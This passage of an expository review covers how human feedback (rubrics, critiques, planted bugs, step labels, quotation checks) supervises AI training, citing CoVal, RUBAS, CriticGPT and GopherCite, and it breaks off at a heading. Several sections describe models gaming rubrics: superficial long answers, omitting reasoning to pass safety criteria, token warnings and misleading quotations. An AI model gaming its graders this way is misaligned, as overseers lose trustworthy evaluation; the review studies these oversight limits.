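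OpenAI released two versions of the data. CoVal-full keeps these conflicts. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged duplicates and selected up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The shorter version is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

To test the criteria, the researchers recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people, who ranked three answers to each of 140 prompts: the original favourite, a version a model had rewritten to follow some of the criteria, and one a model had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. CoVal scores correctly predicted which of two answers an individual preferred a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

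The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better than they predicted individual rankings, because people disagree with one another. They matched the crowd's order for 75 per cent of the pairs with CoVal-full and 76 per cent with CoVal-core. If 65 of 100 people prefer one answer, a score that ranks it first matches the crowd's ranking but disagrees with 35 people.

On the four original answers, agreement with the crowd was only 61 per cent for CoVal-full and 58 per cent for CoVal-core. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. But the lower figures are surprising, because the original answers had a wider range of scores and the researchers found that larger gaps in score usually predict preferences better. The 75 per cent may depend on how the researchers produced the new answers.

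### Calculating a CoVal score

The formula for CoVal-full multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

score = (sum of m × n^(1/4) for all criteria met) / (highest achievable score)

where m is the average rating, with its sign, and n is the number of raters. Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night, and the project has collected these four criteria.

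| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests talking to the neighbour first | +8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to complain to the council | +5 | 16 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends calling the police at once | −6 | 16 | −6 × 2 = −12 | Not met | Met |
| Includes a short script for the conversation | +9 | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Met | Not met |

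The highest possible score is 16 + 10 + 9 = 35. Answer A gets (16 + 9) / 35 = 0.71, and answer B gets (16 + 10 − 12) / 35 = 0.40. The developer can see that answer B lost mainly because it advised calling the police.

The example also shows how much influence one person can have. Sixteen raters count only twice as much as one, so the script one participant asked for counts almost as much as the advice about the council. In CoVal, every criterion a participant wrote has just one rater.

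Averaging also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, it averages zero and has no effect on the score, although it may be what the group cares about most. The published ratings preserve the disagreement for anyone who wants to analyse subgroups separately. Hitzig and colleagues present their formula as one option among many.

### Training models on rubrics

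A rubric score can replace the reward model's score in reinforcement learning, which makes this kind of training possible for tasks without a single correct answer. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used rubrics to train models that act through software tools, for example by managing files. Their rubrics have four parts: whether the model uses tools safely, whether it passes safe inputs to them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user. Each part contains yes-or-no criteria, most of which a program can check. If the criteria met carry a share p of the total weight, the score for that part is

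2p − 1

so a model that meets three of four equally weighted criteria gets 0.5, and one that meets none gets −1. The reward is a weighted average of the four parts.

The model attempts each task eight times, and training compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best attempt has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.14, or about 1.4. A criterion that every attempt meets raises all the rewards equally and has no effect on the advantages. A capable model may therefore learn nothing from general criteria such as "is polite", even if the people who wrote them care a lot about politeness.

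For a model with 8 billion parameters, RUBAS lowered the average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent. A simpler reward, which checked only whether the model refused and which tools it used, lowered it to 24.2 per cent. Training with the rubrics also lowered the model's score for general tool use from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent. But GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, so the result shows the value of detailed criteria, not of criteria written by people.

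### Human and model-written rubrics

Rubrics are expensive to write by hand, so it matters whether models can write them as well as people. The evidence on this differs by subject.

In medicine, Dhole found that a small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote sensible but generic criteria when it had no examples. For the woman in labour, its criteria covered the need for an urgent transfer but missed specific advice, such as what to do about the umbilical cord. By a measure of similarity in wording, 56 per cent of the physicians' criteria had no close match in the model's rubrics. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions reduced this to 41 per cent, but also produced more repetitive criteria.

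Some of the model's criteria had the wrong sign. One assigns −5 points to a reply that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications", which is the right thing to do. Half of the ten criteria in the published example have this fault, and a reply that met all ten would score zero. Dhole also reports that when a language model graded physicians' own replies, they averaged 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics and −0.04 with the generated ones. The wrong signs may help explain this difference.

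The physicians' rubrics have flaws too. In the same example, one criterion awards seven points for mentioning that light pressure can help in prolonged labour, while another deducts ten for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Counting every difference from the physicians' rubrics as the model's mistake therefore overstates how bad the model's rubrics are.

Stronger models need less correction. Loye and colleagues had people revise GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 of their tasks. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, because people tightened criteria that were too permissive or not specific enough. Scores under the original and revised rubrics differed by an average of 0.115 on a scale from −1 to 1. Generating the rubrics again with the same model changed the scores by a similar amount, 0.120. But those changes were random, while the human revisions mostly lowered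 the scores, correcting a consistent leniency. People who wrote rubrics from scratch instead of revising GPT-5.1's might have differed from it more.

For creative and professional writing, model-written criteria can do at least as well as human ones. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose 15 to 20 qualities that a particular piece should have, merge them into five to eight, and describe what each score would look like. They trained a small model on rubrics made this way, then had other models revise their writing using criteria it wrote. DeepSeek-V3.2's revisions scored 0.864 on a writing benchmark with these criteria and 0.838 with human-curated ones. Human-curated criteria worked best for LongCat, and the two kinds did equally well for DeepSeek-V3. An automated critic gave all these scores, so they don't show which revisions human readers would prefer.

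How the model wrote the rubric mattered more than these differences. A small model trained on example texts with rubrics from the three-stage procedure scored 0.816. One trained with rubrics written in a single step scored 0.719, slightly below the 0.725 of a model trained without rubrics.

The difference in subject matter probably explains much of the contrast between these studies. A model can infer from the request that a business proposal needs a budget and a clear structure, but a medical criterion may depend on a fact that isn't in the question, such as what to do when the umbilical cord comes out before the baby. People seem to add most when they know something the model doesn't, or when they notice that a criterion would let a bad answer through.

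### Unusable criteria and superficial compliance

Many criteria that people write are unusable. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students in computer science compared pairs of AI outputs, including texts, images and videos, and wrote criteria by which one output might be better than the other. The students had detailed guidelines, but the researchers still discarded 23 per cent of the examples because the criteria were too vague or too specific. They removed another 15 per cent because the students disagreed about which output was better by the stated criterion. Less careful annotators would probably produce more unusable examples.

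A model may also fail to apply a good criterion. Jin and colleagues first recorded which output each model preferred without any criterion. Accuracy was 26 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criterion conflicted with that preference than when it agreed. Both models are old, but the test is worth repeating with newer graders because people have most reason to write down a criterion when it differs from what a model would do anyway.

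Optimising for a rubric can produce outputs that meet every criterion without serving the rubric's purpose. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on CoVal scores could encourage long answers that cover each item superficially. In RUBAS, a model could satisfy the safety criteria by leaving out its reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty of 0.6 for empty reasoning.

The grader's rule about blood thinners has the same weakness, because it only requires a warning. A chatbot could pass by recommending ibuprofen for a sore back and adding, in the last line, that some medicines interact. Someone on warfarin might still take the drug after reading that answer. The person who wrote the rule would see the problem at once, but the rule doesn't include her reason for wanting a warning.

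Criteria with negative points can prevent some of this. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two medical benchmarks in which penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the difference between the leading models. A model can't avoid such penalties by writing more. But people can only write penalties for faults they anticipate, so developers need people to read high-scoring answers regularly and add criteria for the faults they find.

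### Turning comments into rules

People may find it easier to react to a mistake than to write a rule that would have prevented it. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents an annotation system that uses such reactions. A researcher uploads a codebook, a written guide to which labels to use and when. A language model labels some examples, and the researcher comments in ordinary language on its mistakes.

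The system summarises the comments as general guidance, such as a rule about where one label ends and another begins, rather than adding each comment to the model's instructions. It then displays the proposed change next to the current instructions and saves the new version only if the researcher approves it. The researcher can therefore catch guidance that misrepresents a comment before it affects thousands of labels.

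Yuan and colleagues haven't shown that the comments improve the labels. They ran no study with live users, and the gains they report came from a related feature that derives rules from examples an expert has already labelled. They tested this feature on conversations between people and AI companions, which two trained experts had labelled for qualities such as how intimate a user's disclosure was. The derived rules raised a model's average agreement with one expert from 58.5 to 71.5 per cent, and with the other from 56.1 to 63.5 per cent.

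These experts had the same codebook but gave the same intimacy label to only 34.8 per cent of the messages. Rules derived from expert A's labels produced 75 per cent agreement with A and 41 per cent with B. Rules derived from B's labels produced 71 per cent agreement with B and 51 per cent with A. The comparison used only 35 messages, but the differences are large. The codebook had left much of the decision to each expert's interpretation, and the two sets of rules reflected those different interpretations.

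A developer who asks one expert to approve the rules may therefore get a consistent set that another expert would reject. Having both experts review the same proposed rule could expose the disagreement before training starts. However, if both apply a condition without thinking, neither may notice that it is missing from the rule.

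## Asking people to find and explain faults

A rule covers only the faults its author thought of, but someone reviewing a particular answer can also report faults that nobody anticipated. People usually explain a fault well once they know it is there. However, they often miss faults, and they often suggest no fix or a wrong one.

### Where, why and how to fix it

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". The code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, so a file in "/safedir-old" would also pass. A critique of the code quotes the faulty line (evidence), explains that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder (mechanism), and recommends a function that compares paths properly (procedure).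 A model wrote this critique, but a human reviewer's critique can have the same parts.

Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, had 12 people, 11 of them professional software engineers, work on 27 real bugs in two widely used programs. For each bug, participants received a short report, the code, and a test that failed because of the bug. They then pointed out the faulty statements, explained how the error came about, and wrote a patch.

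Different participants gave essentially the same locations and explanation for the same bug. Their patches were much less reliable. 97 per cent passed the test that had been failing, but the researchers found only 63 per cent correct when they reviewed the code.

One of the bugs made a file-search program list files exactly two days old when a user asked for files less than two days old. The program read the request twice, and the first reading moved its position past the minus sign that meant "less than", so the second reading missed it. One incorrect patch restored the position only for "less than" searches, which left "more than" searches broken. Someone can understand the cause of an error and still overlook some of the cases it affects. Similarly, a grader who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin might suggest naproxen instead, which carries the same risk of bleeding.

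These engineers had an advantage that annotators rarely have, because they knew that every program contained a bug and could see from the failing test what went wrong.

### Finding faults without a hint

Without such help, two people who look for errors in the same text often mark different ones. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) measured agreement between annotators with the F1 score, using the errors one annotator marked as the reference for the other's. Scores were between 0.28 and 0.34 when any overlap between the marked passages counted as a match, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match.

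*How2Everything* (2026) describes a similar problem in annotating step-by-step instructions. Annotators listed the failures that would ruin the result, but their agreement on where the first failure occurred was only 0.307 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. They agreed better on whether the instructions contained any such failure, so the researchers used only that judgment.

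Low agreement can mean that people mark things that aren't errors, or that each person overlooks real errors the other finds. *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers, deals with both possibilities. Two language models annotate the same answers as the two human annotators, in case the people missed something. One annotator then checks every error the other found, and both check the errors the models found. The researchers keep an error only if everyone who checks it agrees. This removes many false reports, but also any real error that one of the two people doesn't recognise.

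### Precision and recall

Two measures separate inventing faults from missing them:

precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

recall = real faults reported / all real faults in the output

Suppose an answer contains five faults. A cautious reviewer reports two, both real, so her precision is 100 per cent and her recall 40 per cent. A model reports eight, of which four are real, so its precision is 50 per cent and its recall 80 per cent. If the reviewer could delete exactly the false reports from the model's list, the resulting critique would have 100 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall.

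Measuring precision requires someone to check each reported fault. Measuring recall is harder because it requires a complete list of the real faults, which nobody has for an ordinary answer. When Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones, they used the human critique as the list, so a model that found a real fault the human had missed lost precision, as if it had invented the fault. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves.

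### Flaws planted in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used planted flaws to test whether a model could help people criticise summaries. Annotators at OpenAI wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and recorded the flaw. Other annotators then wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could. They were told to work long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90 per cent of the time.

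Working alone, these annotators found the planted flaw in 27 per cent of cases. Others, who also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, found it in 45 per cent. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged valid 73 per cent of the criticisms made without the model's help and 71 per cent of those made with it. The model's critiques therefore improved recall with almost no loss of precision, although many of the additional criticisms were minor and the assisted annotators still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

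The critiques also lowered the ratings. For summaries written by a model, annotators working alone found something to criticise in 54 per cent and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, they found something to criticise in 78 per cent and gave an average rating of 4.9.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model that can detect a flaw in an answer can always describe it. They had the model produce two answers and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't describe in its critiques.

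For summaries, the first way did work better, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. For addition and reading comprehension questions, the second way worked better. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes recognise the writing style of an annotator whose summaries tend to be flawed, so it could correctly predict a flaw without knowing what it was. Likewise, an overseer who rejects an answer but can't say why may have noticed a real fault, or may only be reacting to the answer's style.

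### CriticGPT and its human competitors

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per critique.

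The contractors caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know a particular software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers say that some people could surely outperform the models, but that these contractors were representative of those who produced the real training data.

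When the code contained an inserted bug, contractors who didn't know the source of the critiques preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63 per cent of comparisons. The second test was easier for people because it used only errors that an annotator had already noticed.

People's critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. In one published example, CriticGPT criticizes the name of an imported encryption library and the program's failure to use an authentication tag. The researchers note that at least one of its comments on this program is a hallucination, but they don't say which one. A contractor who doesn't know the library would have to investigate both.

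The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often kept or deleted comments but less often added new ones. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors. The teams' rate of invented and trivial faults fell between CriticGPT's rate and that of unaided contractors.

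CriticGPT could also report fewer false bugs if the researchers made its critiques shorter. For each piece of code, a search procedure produced 28 critiques and selected the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger length bonus selects critiques that contain more real bugs but also more invented ones. At the same rate of false reports, teams of people and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT alone. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

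Finding more bugs also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to these problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

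A critic doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it criticises, however. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used a weaker model to stand in for a less capable overseer. On problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weaker model scored 40 per cent and the stronger one 71.67 per cent. With the weaker model's critiques, the stronger one reached 75 per cent. That is only two more correct answers out of 60, and a person's critiques might help more or less than a model's.

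### Inserting a bug to know the truth

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from code that contractors had deliberately damaged. The procedure had four steps:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. She describes the bug as if she had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. She checks that an existing model critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
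4. She ranks three model critiques together with her own description, and the researchers use such rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

The contractor inserted the bug herself, so she doesn't have to find it or guess at its cause. She knows that the reason she gives for the answer is true, and she can easily tell whether a critique mentions the same bug. Contractors agreed with one another much more about this than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

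When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code, the critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that contractors' rankings were less consistent without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse. Unmodified answers have other disadvantages. Many contain no serious fault, and contractors may be unable to check an obscure complaint or notice what a critique has missed.

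Knowing the correct answer probably saves time as well. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), programmers who had the original developer's fix and the failing tests took about three minutes to judge whether a model's explanation of a bug was correct. CriticGPT's contractors, who had no such help, took 50 minutes to write a critique, though that is also a larger task.

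The main weakness of inserted bugs is that they differ from the mistakes models make. The bugs contractors inserted were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones, and CriticGPT learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues suggested having models insert the bugs instead, which might produce more natural mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025) applies this idea to scientific papers, with some models inserting errors and others trying to find them. Even though the inserted errors were known, human annotators disagreed on 11 per cent of 285 judgments about whether a model had identified them.

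### Answers rated "flawless"

CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training answers that a human annotator had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large number of these answers, most of them unrelated to code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing a critique, only 6 per cent received similarly poor ratings.

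The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it had reported one in half of all the answers, for example, contractors would have confirmed a problem in 12 per cent of the total. The contractors may also have accepted some false complaints, since nobody had planted a known fault in these answers. But at least some of the "flawless" ratings probably meant only that the first annotator hadn't found anything wrong.

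### Critiques from thousands of annotators

Planting faults is impractical for many kinds of answer, so developers also collect critiques of ordinary ones. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Each critique had to be 50 to 250 words long and begin by stating how helpful the answer was, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators could check facts online but couldn't use language models.

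Three to five people criticised each answer, and the researchers kept the three critiques whose ratings agreed most. They had read some early critiques and found that outliers tended to be mistaken. For example, one annotator called an answer slightly helpful when four others called it perfect. But an annotator who alone notices a serious error will also be an outlier. The "flawless" answers suggest that this happens, so the filter may remove some of the most valuable critiques along with the mistaken ones. Keeping three critiques preserves some variety, because people who give the same rating may notice different faults.

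A separate group of annotators then edited the answers to follow the critiques. At first, many of them ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues note that deleting text is easier than writing it. They had editors redo the edits that ignored the critiques, and used 3,274 pairs of bad and good edits to train a model to tell them apart.

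Editors didn't record which critiques they used, but they summarized their changes. The researchers had a language model compare each critique with this summary and removed any critique the summary didn't address. This prevents a model from learning to ignore feedback, but it doesn't show whether an editor ignored a critique out of carelessness or because the critique was wrong.

### What happens when critiques get worse

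The editors in HelpSteer3 could ignore a critique because someone else had written it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made critics responsible for the corrected description. A model drafts a detailed description of a short video, and an expert writes what is wrong or missing and how to correct it. The model rewrites the description, and the expert revises the critique until the rewrite is accurate. For example, one draft described an aircraft flying from left to right and producing a large cloud. The expert wrote that it was flying from right to left and that the cloud was already there.

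The researchers selected the top 3 per cent of more than 600 applicants and gave them a month of paid training. A second expert checked every critique, and both experts could earn bonuses for accuracy.

Critics who don't have to produce a corrected answer often leave out the fix. Cen and colleagues estimate that 47 per cent of the critiques of summaries in the dataset by Saunders and colleagues contain no usable correction. For critiques of answers to questions about videos in another dataset, MM-RLHF, the figure is 90 per cent. They use a strict standard, under which an editor must be able to make the correction without consulting the source. One critic wrote that a summary should include the African Union's response to remarks by Donald Trump but didn't say what the response was, so the critique fails, although an editor who had the article would still find it useful.

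To find out how much different faults in a critique matter, the researchers had language models damage the experts' critiques in three ways. The first made a critique inaccurate by adding a false point or replacing a true one. The second made it incomplete by deleting a correction. The third removed the fixes, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

They trained models on each version and tested them on three tasks. The scores for writing descriptions and critiques are BLEU against human references. The middle column shows how often the model preferred the corrected description to the draft. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

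| Critiques used in training | Writing descriptions | Choosing the better description | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, after the second check | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Experts' critiques, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| A correction deleted | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| A false point included | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |

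False points in the critiques did the most damage. A model trained only on corrected descriptions, with no critiques or preferences, scored 12.0 for writing descriptions, so the inaccurate critiques removed almost all the benefit. The second check mattered a great deal even though the experts were highly selected.

The ranking of the three kinds of damage is less certain than the size of the losses. If a critique contained only one correction, the instructions for making it incomplete were to replace it with a statement that the description was accurate, which made the critique false as well as incomplete. The researchers made the same replacement in some critiques when they removed the fixes. The scores for writing critiques also fell partly because the models imitated damaged critiques while BLEU compared their output with intact ones.

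The experiment provides little evidence about how people explain why something is wrong. A video description is wrong simply because the video shows something else, so the experts had little to explain beyond where the error was and what the correct details were. In medicine or programming, a critic may also need to explain why a plausible answer is wrong before anyone can correct it.

### Model critics in daily use

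Model critics now review code as part of ordinary software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CriticGPT that reviews every change OpenAI's engineers propose. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for this work. The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, which helps it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

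OpenAI gave precision priority over recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The team expresses the value of a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a comment has a 50 per cent chance of being correct about a bug that would take an hour to repair later, it saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. If the bug would take only ten minutes to repair, the comment saves 5 − 5 − 5 = −5 minutes on average, so the reviewer should leave it out.

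A critic used in training needs different priorities from a reviewer that reports to people. It can report too many faults without tiring anyone, but if it misses a fault, the model being trained may be rewarded for it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the critic and the reviewer as separate systems. They also warn that teams may take a lack of comments as proof that the code is safe, which would be especially risky with a reviewer designed to leave out uncertain findings.

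Developers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. This is a convenient measure of precision, but a developer may make an unnecessary change or ignore a real bug. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) uses a similar measure for its own review bot, the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopt. It measures recall as the bot's share of all adopted suggestions, including those from people, so a bug that neither the bot nor a person mentions doesn't lower the bot's recall. The bot also usually comments first, so it gets credit for obvious faults that a human reviewer would have found a little later.

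Having experts review the critiques measures precision more directly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists checked models' critiques of AI agents that handled customer requests or analysed data. For each error a model reported, they judged whether the location and the explanation were right. They agreed with the best model's location in about 88 per cent of cases, but with its reasoning in only about 65 per cent. Training on a critique that locates an error correctly could therefore still teach a model the wrong explanation for it. The experts reviewed an agent's work only if a model had reported an error in it, because searching the rest would have taken too long, so the dataset can't show how many errors no model caught.

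## Asking people to check an explanation a model has written

A model's critique can locate an error and still explain it wrongly, so someone has to check the explanation. Developers hope that people can do this even when they couldn't have written the explanation themselves. For example, a grader who knows little pharmacology might look up warfarin and ibuprofen to confirm a critique. Psychological experiments partly support this hope by showing that people judge arguments better than they produce them, at least when they disagree with the conclusion.

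### Rejecting one's own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had 237 people solve five logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five conclusions and wrote down why. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their answers. On one problem, the researchers falsely told participants they had chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

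About half the participants later said they had noticed the switch. Of the others, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of the arguments for invalid answers and 41 per cent of those for valid ones.

A second experiment added a quick first answer. Its 174 participants then had to justify that answer and could change it. Writing the justification did little to correct mistakes. Participants changed 17 per cent of their invalid answers and 13 per cent of their valid ones. Those who later judged their own arguments, believing they were someone else's, rejected 69 per cent of the invalid ones and 43 per cent of the valid ones.

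People were therefore more critical of arguments they thought weren't theirs, and better at telling the good ones from the bad. But they were still poor judges by an overseer's standards. Given 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments, people with these rejection rates would accept 57 valid and 31 invalid ones, so about a third of the arguments they accepted would be invalid.

Participants also had a reason to look for faults, because the argument contradicted the answer they believed they had given. Trouche and colleagues cite older research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and barely distinguished valid from invalid ones. A grader who already finds a model's answer reasonable is in the same position when reading its explanation. Developers could have graders write down their own answer before seeing the model's, but this would make them more critical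 only when the two answers differ.

Distrusting a source may not make people more discerning about its arguments. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. The source didn't seem to affect the ratings. Mercier and Sperber do expect a speaker's status to influence how much effort people put into understanding an argument. A warning that a model wrote the explanation might therefore change how long graders spend on it without changing what they conclude from a careful reading.

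### Answers with quotations attached

Evidence should be the easiest kind of explanation to check, since a person only has to compare it with the answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answered questions using web pages from a Google search and supported each answer with a quotation. GopherCite could quote only text that appeared word for word in the source, which guaranteed that the quotations were genuine.

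Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. An answer counted as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters also chose the better of two answers, and the researchers used about 33,000 of these comparisons to fit a reward model.

In the best version of the system, the reward model picked one of 64 candidate answers. Raters judged 80 per cent of the chosen answers to factual questions both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5 per cent of reference answers with passages that people had selected from Wikipedia. On questions that needed a longer explanation, the system scored 67 per cent. When it declined to answer the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest reward scores, its results rose to about 90 per cent on factual questions and 80 per cent on those needing a longer explanation.

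GopherCite showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. A genuine quotation can support a false answer if the page it comes from is wrong or describes a fictional world. The system used whatever pages the search returned. Menick and colleagues also found that GopherCite could select misleading evidence from authoritative sources.

This problem arises partly because GopherCite wrote its answer first and then a quotation to go with it. The quotation had to fit the answer, but nothing required it to represent the page. Because it came after the answer, it also didn't necessarily show why the model had given that answer.

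Suppose a chatbot tells the patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen with food, and quotes a leaflet that recommends this to avoid an upset stomach. The quotation is accurate and supports the advice, but the leaflet's next paragraph says that people on blood thinners should not take the drug. The rater sees only the quotation. She would have to open the leaflet to discover the problem, and she has little reason to because the quotation looks sufficient. Menick and colleagues suggested that debate, in which another model could object to a misleading quotation, might help.

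### Marking each step of a solution

When a model writes out its solution to a mathematics problem, people don't have to work out how it leads to the answer, as they do with a quotation, and can check it one step at a time. Process supervision trains models on these checks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4.

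Labellers chose one of three labels for each step:

- Positive: the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it brings the solution closer.
- Neutral: the step meets the same standards but makes no progress.
- Negative: anything else.

For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Seeing the answer could help them notice their own misunderstandings. Before starting the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 test problems.

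At first, labellers could also write a step themselves if all of the model's suggestions were bad. But the solutions often got stuck in reasonable steps that led nowhere, or needed constant correction. The researchers switched to showing labellers complete solutions that they only had to check, mostly ones that ended in a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. These solutions were almost certain to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. A later simulation suggested that selecting solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

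A step label contains much less information than a critique, because the labeller only marks where the model's explanation goes wrong, without saying why.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels. It estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution with n steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The reward model solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems by choosing the solution it rated highest from many attempts at each. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 61.3 per cent for choosing the most common answer.

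The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large reward model, instead of human labellers, labelled the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. Small models trained on the step labels did better. Labels that locate mistakes are evidently useful training data, even when a model supplies them instead of a person.

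### How small error rates add up

Multiplying the probabilities also shows why long solutions are hard to check. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A solution with n steps is then free of mistakes with probability 0.99ⁿ. Now suppose a labeller catches 80 per cent of the wrong steps and never objects to a correct one. She accepts a step if it is correct (99 per cent of steps) or if it is wrong and she misses it (0.2 per cent). The probability that a solution she accepts has no mistakes is

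(0.99 / 0.992)ⁿ

| Steps in the solution | Solutions without a mistake | Accepted solutions that contain a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2% |
| 50 | 61% | 10% |
| 200 | 13% | 33% |

False alarms add up in the same way. A labeller who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct steps would reject about 40 per cent of flawless 50-step solutions.

Real mistakes aren't independent, and a model sometimes corrects an earlier one, so these figures only illustrate the problem. They may also overstate the labeller's accuracy, since a labeller is unlikely to read the two-hundredth step as carefully as the first.

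### What replaced the labellers

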